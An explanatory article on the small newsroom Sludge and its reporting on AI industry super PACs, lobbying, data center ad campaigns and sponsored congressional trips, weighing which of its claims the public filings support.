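# Sludge's reporting on AI industry lobbying and super PACs

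## What is Sludge, and which records does it work from?

Sludge is a small American news outlet that investigates lobbying and money in politics. David Moore and Donald Shaw founded it in 2018, and both still report for it. Since August 2025 it has regularly covered the artificial intelligence industry's election spending, lobbyists, and gifts to party committees, as well as the trips the industry's allies offer to congressional aides. Most of this work starts from documents that people are required to file with government offices, so what Sludge can prove depends largely on the disclosure rules.

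### From a blockchain start-up to a two-person newsroom

Moore and Shaw had both worked on OpenCongress, a website for following bills and money in the US Congress. Moore ran the nonprofit behind it, the Participatory Politics Foundation. Shaw had also reported for MapLight, where he compared campaign contributions with votes. They published Sludge's first stories on June 11, 2018. In *Meet the Sludge Team*, published the same day, Velasquez (2018), one of their three hires, promised reporting on "the ways industries launder their agendas through independent groups."

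Sludge's start-up money came from Civil, a company that wanted to rebuild journalism on a blockchain, the shared, tamper-resistant ledger that underlies cryptocurrencies. GIJN's *Can Civil's Blockchain Save Journalism?* described a plan in which members would buy a token called CVL and use it to vote on which newsrooms could join and whether newsrooms had broken the network's ethics rules. ConsenSys, a blockchain developer, put in $5 million, of which Civil set aside $1 million for its first newsrooms. Moore hoped the system would help Sludge collect small payments from readers. It was never very clear how tokens would produce new income. When GIJN's reporter pressed a Civil co-founder about this, the co-founder kept returning to governance.

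Sludge's share paid five full-time salaries, according to *How Civil Didn't Save Journalism* (Hobbs, 2020). Then, in the fall of 2018, Civil's public token sale raised only a small fraction of its $8 million minimum. Civil had promised journalists part of their pay in tokens, and *I had to borrow money to pay my rent* (Benton, 2018) reported that many had not received what they had been led to expect. Jay Cassano, one of Sludge's first reporters, resigned that November and accused Civil of defrauding him, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles advocacy groups.

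Civil's grants ran out in March 2019. A Kickstarter campaign raised a little over $26,000, and by the outlet's first anniversary three people were left. Moore (2019), in *Sludge Turns One*, counted more than 230 original stories in twelve months. But in October 2019 Sludge announced that it would go into "hibernation" unless it found money by Halloween. Hundreds of readers signed up. Moore (2019), in *Fund Drive Update*, reported that the month brought in slightly more than the previous nine combined, and he expected a small grant to cover the rest of the year. By May 2020 only the two founders were left on staff.

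The Participatory Politics Foundation has helped support Sludge since April 2020, and its *Our Projects* page now lists Sludge as the foundation's current project. Directories that say Sludge was founded in 2009 are using the foundation's founding year. Sludge says it takes no money from advertisers, interest groups or corporations. Find Your News, a directory of nonprofit outlets, calls it "a two-person newsroom primarily supported by small donations from readers."

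That is probably still right, though foundations matter more than the phrase suggests. Grantable's *Participatory Politics Foundation*, a profile drawn from tax filings, lists about $500,000 in grants to the foundation between 2020 and 2024. The 2024 grants totaled $163,000, mostly from the New York Community Trust. Impala's *Participatory Politics Foundation* lists the foundation's 2024 revenue as $449,700, so grants made up about 36 percent. That share is rough, because both numbers come from aggregators and a grantmaker's accounting year may not match the foundation's.

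Sludge began with memberships at $5 a month, and it now also keeps parts of some stories behind a paywall, with a 14-day free trial. Its newsletter is free. In a review of its 2022 stories on democracy, Sludge (2023) put the mailing list at more than 125,000 recipients, and partner outlets republish some of its work for larger audiences.

Sludge regularly targets Democrats. In 2018 it reported that Senator Dianne Feinstein had failed to disclose her husband's Facebook stock, and several of its AI stories concern Democratic governors, lawmakers and their aides. InfluenceWatch still complains that Sludge goes after opponents of left-of-center policies. The founders do have a cause, since Moore's foundation has advocated full public financing of elections.

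### The paper trail

Sludge's AI reports draw on six kinds of record, and the filing rules differ a good deal.

| Record | Who files it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC report | The committee's treasurer, with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) | Quarterly or monthly in election years, twice a year or monthly otherwise; large expenditures within 24 or 48 hours |
| Lobbying disclosure | Lobbying firms, and organizations with lobbyists on staff, with Congress | Every quarter |
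| Gift travel disclosure | The lawmaker or aide who traveled, with papers from the sponsor | After each trip: within 15 days in the House, 30 in the Senate |
| IRS political report | Party groups that work on state elections, with the Internal Revenue Service | Quarterly or monthly in election years, twice a year or monthly otherwise |
| Financial disclosure | Members of Congress, candidates and senior aides | Every year; larger stock trades within 45 days |
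| Attendee list | Nobody; a source leaks it | When a source is willing |

**Election spending.** A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Money it spends for or against a candidate without any campaign's involvement is called an independent expenditure. Its treasurer must name everyone who gives more than $200 in a year and say which candidate each expenditure supports or opposes. These disclosures give Sludge solid evidence for its election stories, including those on Leading the Future, the super PAC network that AI investors and executives launched in August 2025.

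These records can omit both the original source of a super PAC's money and its final recipient. A donor may be a dark money group, a nonprofit (usually a 501(c)(4)) that can spend on politics without naming its donors, so the public learns the nonprofit's name but not who funded it. Sludge has reported that party leaders' super PACs increasingly take in money this way. A super PAC must also name each company it pays, but not the other companies that company then pays. Birnbaum (2026), in *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, covered a complaint about this from the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group. The center alleges that two committees in Leading the Future's network, Think Big and American Mission, sent more than 90 percent of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence.

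In lobbying disclosures, outside firms report what each client paid them, while a company with its own lobbyists reports its total lobbying costs for the quarter. Both must list the issues and bills they worked on, the lobbyists involved, and the chambers or agencies those lobbyists contacted. They must also list the lobbyists' past government jobs, which reporters use to trace people who move between government and lobbying. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, for example, lists a lobbyist who had been chief of staff to two members of the House.

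Companies don't have to break down their reported lobbying spending by issue. Meta reports one figure for its lobbying on AI, taxes, privacy and antitrust, so a story that cites its quarterly spending alongside an AI bill doesn't show how much Meta spent on that bill. Counting the lobbyists who list AI is more reliable, but it treats someone who mentioned AI once the same as someone who worked on nothing else. Lobbyists also don't have to name the officials they met or say which side they took.

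**Sponsored travel.** House rules bar members and staff from accepting a gift worth more than $50 from a lobbyist. Yet Sludge's *How Lobbyists Wine and Dine Members of Congress Despite Gift Ban* (2024) reports that lobbying groups, and nonprofits funded by corporate trade associations, pay for thousands of their trips each year. The paperwork is unusually detailed. An officer of the sponsoring organization must complete the House's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* and give every traveler a copy within ten days of their return. Before leaving, aides must explain how the trip relates to their duties and, if the sponsor employs a registered lobbyist, justify a second night's lodging. The lodging requirement may not apply to a nonprofit that has lobbyists on its board but none on its payroll.

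Sponsors attach an agenda to their filings, sometimes timed to the minute. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, filed one for its August 2025 boot camp for congressional staff. It starts with the 7:00 a.m. flight out of Washington and includes a three-hour simulation of a National Security Council meeting about AI in a crisis. Agendas list the planned sessions and often the speakers, but they don't record what people said, such as what an executive told an aide over dinner.

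These filings are also awkward to work with because the House releases them as PDFs. When the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism at the University of Maryland analyzed more than 17,000 House trips, the work took more than 50 students, according to IRE's *Student-built database shows lawmakers skirting travel rules*. Sludge has two people, but it has built several AI stories on travel filings, beginning with *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* (2025).

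**Party committees.** The national parties report to the FEC, but groups that help elect governors and other state officials, such as the Democratic Governors Association, report to the IRS. These groups may take unlimited checks directly from companies, and they must name anyone who gives $200 or more in a year, so a reader can see that an AI company gave, when and how much. The filings rarely tie a company's gift to a particular governor because the money is pooled, and the groups do not have to disclose what access a donor got in return.

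Sludge uses the financial disclosures that members of Congress must file, which list their assets and those of their spouses and dependent children. Members report values in broad bands, such as $15,001 to $50,000, so any total for a portfolio is a range. In its first year, Sludge built a data set of every member's holdings. Sludge's *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (2025) lists lawmakers' technology stocks alongside the donations they had raised. Such holdings are evidence of a conflict of interest, but they don't show whether it affected a vote.

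Closed events may leave no public filing, so Sludge also works from leaked lists. For *Dem Governors Gathered With AI Lobbyists Ahead of Trump Preemption EO*, Moore and Shaw (2025) used an attendee list for the Democratic Governors Association's annual meeting in Phoenix. They matched names on it with lobbying disclosures and found that OpenAI's Chan Park had been lobbying Congress, the Commerce Department and the White House on AI. Such a list gives names and employers, but it does not prove that everyone on it attended or that any of them spoke to a governor. No public office holds a copy, so readers have to trust the reporters about what it contains, whereas they can check an FEC report themselves.

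### The fight over state AI laws

Much of the money and lobbying that Sludge follows concerns whether states may write their own AI rules. California's governor signed SB 53, a safety law for large AI developers, in September 2025, and New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, that June. OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet's Waymo have led the industry's push for preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws.

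On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from the Republican budget bill. Supporters then tried to add the ban to the annual defense bill. On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Negotiators left it out.

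President Trump bypassed Congress on December 11, 2025, with an executive order on state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over those laws, and it made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The White House asked Congress for a national standard on March 20, 2026, and lobbyists shifted their efforts to Congress, where the decision would be made, according to Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026).

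Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill on June 4 that would preempt state AI laws for three years. The leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission refused to back it the same day, saying in the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, 2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment."

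As of late November 2026, none of the main federal attempts to override state AI laws had become law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The leading bill is now the FRONTIER Act, from the same two sponsors. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for businesses that use AI. On November 19 Trahan proposed "floor preemption," which would leave states more power by overriding only state laws less protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and the bill's sponsors are rewriting it along those lines.

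## What did Sludge report about AI money in elections?

Sludge's election coverage follows two rival groups of AI donors. Leading the Future's donors want light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. Public First Action, a nonprofit partly funded by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wants safety rules and wants states to remain free to write their own. Sludge published its main findings in three reports, on Leading the Future's launch (August 2025), both groups' spending in the primaries (April 2026), and campaigns for data centers (September 2026). Public filings support most of the sums in these reports. Two broader claims are less well supported: that the AI groups had won nearly all their races, and that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, backed Leading the Future.

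### A campaign copied from crypto

Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. According to The Argument, an online magazine, Fairshake spent $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against Katie Porter's Senate campaign in California and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York. All three lost. The magazine wrote that the defeats had probably made other candidates wary of proposing crypto rules.

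Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, compared the AI industry group Leading the Future with the crypto industry's Fairshake. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had funded Fairshake, launched Leading the Future with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of the new group's two leaders, Josh Vlasto, had been a Fairshake spokesperson since 2023 and had earlier worked for Senator Chuck Schumer. The other, Zac Moffatt, ran a Republican digital firm. Leading the Future said it had $100 million and would combine federal and state super PACs with 501(c)(4) nonprofits, as Fairshake does. It also planned scorecards for candidates, which a group founded by the crypto exchange Coinbase had already tried.

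Like Fairshake, Leading the Future sought support in both parties, so it set up a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican one, American Mission. According to The Intercept (2026), such a split helps attract donors who will only give to one party, and the extra names make it harder to see where the money came from. A voter who sees a Think Big ad has no reason to suspect that AI investors paid for it.

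Moore also reported that Ron Conway, a Silicon Valley investor and major Democratic donor, had given Fairshake $500,000, then broke with it in 2024 over $12 million in ads for Brown's Republican opponent. A year later he was helping to fund Leading the Future, along with Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. Fortune (2025) named the same three backers and reported that the group would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

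Meta announced its own super PAC on the day Moore's story came out, with plans to spend tens of millions of dollars on California candidates who favored lighter regulation of technology, especially AI. Chenoweth (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that AI super PACs on both sides were putting money into state elections by August 2026. Totals for congressional races therefore understate what the industry spent on elections.

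### From four donors to the ads against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who co-authored the RAISE Act, ran in the 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the AI industry had spent more than $2.4 million to defeat him by April 9. FEC filings show most of the route that money took.

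Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million. Their $50 million was nearly everything that Leading the Future and its two arms reported raising in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave another $25 million in the first three months of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). During those months, Leading the Future sent $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission, and $3 million to a state committee in Florida.

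Think Big paid for ads against Bores. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future's network had spent more than $8.1 million against him by the June primary. The $5 million transfer could not have covered that, so the network must have put in more. Nobody can match one donor's dollar to one ad, because Leading the Future pools its donors' money. The money also becomes harder to trace when the network pays the Delaware companies that the Campaign Legal Center complained about. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an analysis by The Intercept, puts those payments at more than $30 million.

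Shaw noticed that the network claimed to have raised more than $125 million in 2025 and to have started 2026 with about $70 million in cash, but its three federal committees had reported raising only a little over $50 million.

The most likely explanation is that the $125 million included money the FEC doesn't track and money that donors had promised but not yet paid. The cash figure suggests that much of the money was in state committees or in Build American AI, a dark money group allied with Leading the Future. Committees that had raised about $50 million couldn't be holding $70 million, so if the claim was true, at least about $20 million was somewhere else. The $25 million that Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave in early 2026 equals what the two founders had given in 2025, so it looks like the second installment of a pledge. The filings don't show how much of the gap each explanation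 accounts for.

### Was OpenAI a backer?

The summary of Moore's August 2025 story named OpenAI itself as a source of the $100 million, which was probably wrong. The story credited the launch to Brockman, and Shaw's later list of major donors includes the Brockmans but not OpenAI. A company that gives to a super PAC appears in the filings under its own name, and Shaw's list does include companies such as Perplexity.

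Sludge's wording later became more careful. The summary of its September 2026 report referred to "OpenAI's president," although the article also called Build American AI "OpenAI-tied." Other outlets have been just as imprecise. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described super PACs "backed by OpenAI," though *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) named OpenAI's president and its investors.

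"Funded in large part by OpenAI's president and his wife" is accurate and almost as newsworthy as the looser phrase. A personal gift doesn't commit the company's money, and Brockman's colleagues may disagree with it. Stan reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The looser phrase does have some basis, because Brockman is one of OpenAI's most senior executives and his super PAC wants the same federal preemption that OpenAI has lobbied for.

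### What the two sides want

Leading the Future argues that the United States needs one national framework for AI because stricter state rules would hold the country back in competition with China. After the Bores race, Vlasto said the group would keep backing candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails," according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Some of its endorsements fit that position. Think Big endorsed business-friendly Democrats such as Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, but also Yvette Clarke of New York, who has proposed rules for AI systems used in housing, employment and credit.

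Leading the Future's campaign against Bores is harder to explain on policy grounds. According to a press report reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the network came to support the final version of a state law, apparently the RAISE Act, after changes to the bill, but kept opposing a lawmaker who had backed the earlier version. This suggests the network wanted to make an example of Bores, as Fairshake had done with Brown.

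Public First Action also supports AI development, but it argues that companies should have to meet safety and transparency standards and that states should be able to set stronger ones. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded the group. Carson said that if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law, preemption of state laws would be "a natural part of our constitutional order." The two groups therefore disagree mostly about how much protection Congress must provide before it overrides the states.

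By April 2026, Public First Action had raised at least $50 million, including $20 million that Anthropic gave in February. It has an arm for each party, the Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Sledge added that Anthropic does not allow its money for the nonprofit to be spent on elections. But a restricted gift can still free up other donors' money for campaigns. Like Build American AI, Public First Action is a dark money group.

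Shaw treated Anthropic as an interested party. He recalled that in 2024 it lobbied to loosen SB 1047, a California safety bill, objecting to enforcement before any harm had occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill and later signed the much weaker SB 53.

### Did the AI groups win "nearly all the races"?

According to the summary of Shaw's April report, the industry groups had so far "won nearly all the races they've thrown their money at." But three weeks earlier, the Associated Press had published *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026), which reported that the two industries had mostly lost there.

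The two reports conflict less than they seem to, because most of the money that failed in Illinois came from crypto. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counts $10.3 million in crypto money against Senate candidate Juliana Stratton and $2.5 million against House candidate La Shawn Ford, both of whom won. Shaw's summary may have been a fair count of the AI groups' races up to that point, but it came before their most expensive contest.

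Bores came second to Micah Lasher in that contest, the June primary in New York. Leading the Future had spent its $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First had spent about $15 million for him. Neither had spent heavily to elect Lasher. Fortune (2026) reported that he was already expected to win and was backed by a $10 million contribution from former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores and he lost, but the group gained little in policy, because the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers. The attack may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI rules, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future stepped in and ended up within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in saying so, but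 Leading the Future didn't celebrate the result. A press report reposted by Encode AI cited a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy who thought it was unlikely to attack another candidate that way.

The November results were worse for the industry. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, most of it before November, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) and the tracker that Stan cites. In the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either network lost. The table lists the competitive races in which one of the two networks spent money. It draws mainly on *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), published the morning after the election, when four other races were still too close to call.

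| Race | What the network spent | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 million for Darline Graham by White's count, $4.8 million by Stan's | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost |
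| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in the primary | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future lost both of its races in the table, and Public First won two of its three. Another AI group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, backed losing Republicans in the Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas Senate races.

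These numbers are small because the AI groups mostly stayed out of competitive races in the fall. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, while the two main networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. Leading the Future could have afforded to spend more. It reported $34 million in cash in October, spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and still had just over $20 million at the end. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, thinks the companies underestimated how much the public disliked data centers and AI. Another explanation is that a primary often decides who will hold a safe seat, and few people vote in it, so money has more effect there.

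A win rate is also a poor measure of a group's influence, because a group that backs candidates in safe seats will have an excellent record whether or not its money changed any results. Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. By White's slightly different count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favorite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. If it had lost all 18, its win rate would still have been 80 percent. About half of its money went to candidates who lost.

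AI groups have made similar choices. In the spring of 2026, Leading the Future spent more than $686,000 in the last days of a special election for Marjorie Taylor Greene's former House seat in Georgia, according to *The AI Midterms, The OpenAI Serial Liar Problem*, a newsletter from Tech Oversight, a group critical of the industry. The district is normally safe for Republicans, and the Republican won. A win rate gives that race the same weight as an $8 million race in Manhattan.

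Citation Needed's *Elections*, the tracker behind the $79 million figure, generally treats a group's goal as achieved if a candidate it supported wins or one it opposed loses. The AI industry was on both sides of the Bores race, so by that test some part of it would succeed whoever won.

Backing favorites can be worth the money as a way to reward allies and give lawmakers who are certain to be in the next Congress a reason to take a group's calls. Fear of a Fairshake-style campaign may also lead a candidate to drop a bill, which election results wouldn't show. But a win rate can't support these claims about influence over lawmakers. Competitive races are better evidence of whether the money changed who won, and the AI groups did poorly in them.

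### The campaign for data centers

By late summer much of the political argument about AI had moved to data centers, the large computing sites that AI companies need. On August 31, 2026, Build American AI announced a campaign to defend them, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) had the news first and reported that the group held about $50 million in cash.

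In *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, Moore (2026) connected the campaign to the people behind Leading the Future and to the projects at stake, such as OpenAI's planned $15 billion site in Port Washington, Wisconsin. Leading the Future's affiliates had by then spent more than $28 million on independent expenditures in congressional races. Build American AI also planned a new super PAC, Building the Future, to support state as well as federal candidates. The $50 million is the group's own figure.

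Moore's most original finding was about the Data Center Coalition, the largest trade association for data centers. Since 2024 the coalition has set up advocacy groups in eight states, with names such as Virginia Connects and Texas Connects. Sludge added up the YouTube views for the groups' ads in five states and got nearly 54 million. Anyone can repeat this kind of count, and it gives a sense of the scale of a campaign that had drawn less attention than the super PACs. It doesn't measure how many people saw the ads, since one person can account for many views, or whether the ads persuaded anyone.

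Moore also checked the ads' claims, including one that data centers across the country "are paying their own energy costs." Mike Jacobs, an energy analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, disputed this because the cost of building new power plants is usually left out and some transmission agreements spread costs to all customers. Stan reported that voters still sided against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November.

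### AI investors and the Democrats

In the fall of 2026, Sludge reported on wealthy AI investors who give to Democratic groups. Moore (2026), in *Tech Billionaire John Doerr Funnels Millions to Democrats*, reported that a nonprofit set up by Doerr, the chair of the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, gave more than $10 million to Democratic dark money groups in 2025. Shaw (2026), in *House Dems’ Super PAC Attacks Republicans Over Data Center Money*, found that House Majority PAC, which is close to the party's House leaders, ran ads in at least nine races accusing Republicans of doing favors for the data center industry. Over the same weeks, the PAC took more than $10 million from donors with financial ties to data centers, including the chief executive of the chipmaker AMD. Moore (2026), in *AI-Invested Hedge Fund Billionaire Is Bankrolling Democrats’ 'What’s Next' Conference*, traced about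 76 percent of the $17.5 million raised by MD PAC, a committee that supports centrist Democrats, to the hedge fund manager Stephen Mandel and his wife Susan. Mandel's fund held nearly $1.2 billion of stock in Nebius, an AI infrastructure company. The House Majority PAC story is the strongest of the three, because the PAC was taking the kind of money it attacked Republicans for taking. The filings show that Mandel gave a large sum and had a large financial interest in AI, but a billionaire with a broad portfolio may give to centrist Democrats for reasons unrelated to AI.

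## What did Sludge report about lobbying and access to officials?

Sludge has also reported on how AI companies reach people already in office through lobbyists, sponsored trips for congressional aides, a private meeting with governors, and gifts to the committees that help elect attorneys general. The sums in these stories are mostly accurate, but some of the claims are overstated. One story presents a count of lobbyist-client pairs as a count of people. In another, Sludge says that aides who took an industry trip were drafting the federal AI bill, but the trip's paperwork doesn't support that.

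### How many lobbyists work on AI?

*AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) reported that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025. The watchdog group Public Citizen counted 3,570 of them, or 26 percent of the total. Moore also wrote that the number of lobbyists working on AI rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025. The two 2025 figures can't both be counts of people.

In the Public Citizen report *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched House lobbying disclosures for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centers. They found 3,570 people who had reported lobbying on at least one of these during the year. The 6,110 figure counts each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, so someone who lobbied on AI for five clients counts five times. Tanglis and O'Grady made it easy to mistake this figure for a number of people by writing that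 clients "hired" 6,110 lobbyists, but they had explained the method just before.

The number of lobbyists listing AI grew by 168 percent from 2022 to 2025, and the number of lobbyist-client pairs grew by 265 percent. The average rose from about 1.3 AI clients per lobbyist to 1.7, so most of the growth came from more lobbyists listing AI, and a smaller part came from more AI clients per lobbyist.

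Some of those lobbyists were doing similar work before. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech lobbying group Chamber of Progress, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* that anyone who had lobbied on tech policy had "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist. But Public Citizen's search also misses anyone who lobbied for a data center and wrote only "energy infrastructure" on the form. Moore mentioned that gap. His story also said that AI had more lobbyists than defense or energy, but he left out Tanglis and O'Grady's warning that this comparison isn't like for like. Defense and energy are official categories on the disclosure form, while lobbyists write AI in as a detail under some other category.

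Moore also wrote that these lobbyists overwhelmingly work for corporate interests. Corporations and their trade groups account for 82 percent of the pairs, but they include Walmart, Netflix and the medical device maker Medtronic. Software and services companies make up only 30 percent of the corporate share. Some corporate clients are fighting the AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to stop AI developers from weakening copyright, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. The 82 percent figure therefore doesn't measure support for light regulation or for preemption.

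That payment is part of the almost $130 million that lobbying firms earned from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The total could be too low because it leaves out companies' in-house lobbyists, or too high because it counts a client's whole fee even if some of the work was on other issues. Moore cited a different figure, the more than $105 million that 11 big tech companies spent on all federal lobbying. The two totals overlap, so adding them would count some spending twice.

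The AI labs still spend much less than the largest tech companies, but their spending is growing quickly. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $360,000 and OpenAI $560,000, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $2 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reported that those two and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

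Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." Anthropic backs safety rules and outspent OpenAI on lobbying in each of the first two quarters of 2026. But much of Anthropic's lobbying concerned its own problems with the government, including export controls and a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models, so a rise in a lab's lobbying spending may have little to do with state AI laws.

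### Trips for congressional aides

During the August 2025 recess, congressional aides took sponsored trips to Aspen, Silicon Valley, Israel and Vietnam. On many of the trips, tech companies spoke to them about AI, and Sludge reported that the agendas typically included no balancing views from watchdog groups.

Moore (2026), in *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips*, used travel filings to trace trips sponsored by the Innovative Future Collective, a nonprofit founded in December 2024. The collective took senior aides to San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London, where they stayed at a five-star hotel on Grosvenor Square. The aides visited companies such as Meta, Amazon, Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril. Of the 15 people on the collective's advisory committee, 12 were current or recent corporate lobbyists, and at least six of those lobbied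 for AI companies, including OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz.

The headline goes a little further than this, because advising a group isn't the same as paying for its trips. The collective doesn't name its donors, but Shaw (2026), in *Democrats' Fundraisers Are Also Running AI's Congressional Access Operation*, found that Google and Amazon list it among the organizations they fund. That is stronger evidence than the committee's makeup, because it shows two companies funding a group that takes aides on tours of those companies. The collective told Sludge that it "does not engage in advocacy," and describes its trips as educational.

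Its founders, Ashley Kennedy and Tonya Fulkerson, raise money for Democratic Senate campaigns, including those of Jacky Rosen and Haley Stevens, so a Democratic senator's aide could be the guest of people who raise money for that senator's campaign. Sludge later described a similar overlap on the House side, where Helen Milby raises money for the centrist New Democrats and runs a nonprofit that connects tech executives with Congress.

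### Did the aides who went to Austin write the AI bill?

Sludge's June 2026 story *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that the ITI Institute had flown a dozen aides to Austin for three days with Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. The institute's parent, the Information Technology Industry Council, is a trade group that lobbies for preemption and had 45 lobbyists who listed AI as an issue in 2025. On June 4, "four days after the staffers returned," Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their draft preemption bill, which the council's chief executive praised.

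The institute's filing with the U.S. House of Representatives dates the trip May 26 to 28, so the draft came out a week after the group got home. Shaw probably took his date from an ethics committee letter in the same file. The letter concerns one Foreign Affairs Committee aide who had permission to stay until May 31 and didn't use the sponsor's flight back. The list of participants does have twelve names, but according to a footnote, two of them never went. One was the legislative director for Valerie Foushee, a co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission, and Shaw counts that aide among the travelers.

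The filing also contains little evidence that the travelers were drafting the bill. Of the nearly 80 aides the institute invited, two worked for Obernolte and none worked for Trahan. Neither of Obernolte's aides is on the list of participants. Three lawyers from the House Energy and Commerce Committee went. They may have worked on the draft, since their committee oversees AI, but the filing doesn't show that they did. The trip also came late for anyone hoping to shape the text. The draft ran to 269 pages and, by Obernolte's account in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026), reflected negotiations between the parties, so most of it must have existed before the trip.

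In the story itself, Shaw made the more careful claim that the aides came from offices that would decide what happened to AI legislation. That claim is well supported. Besides the committee lawyers, the group included aides to Tom Emmer, the House majority whip, and Ted Lieu, another co-chair of the Democrats' commission. What they heard in Austin could still affect how they handle later versions of the bill.

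The agenda included tours of a Samsung chip factory, an Amazon warehouse and a supercomputing center at the University of Texas, as well as lunch at a minor-league ballpark with a session on how baseball uses AI to call balls and strikes. Nearly all the speakers came from companies, the university or the trade group, and none from a labor union, a consumer group or an AI safety organization. The agenda didn't list state AI laws as a topic, though several speakers worked in government affairs and the trade group's general counsel spoke at the first dinner.

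The trip's costs were modest. The institute spent about $1,245 on the Foreign Affairs aide. The Consumer Technology Association spent about $2,240 on one traveler to the CES trade show in Las Vegas that January, according to its filing with the U.S. House of Representatives. The companies benefited mainly from getting most of three days in Austin with the people who handle tech policy for Congress.

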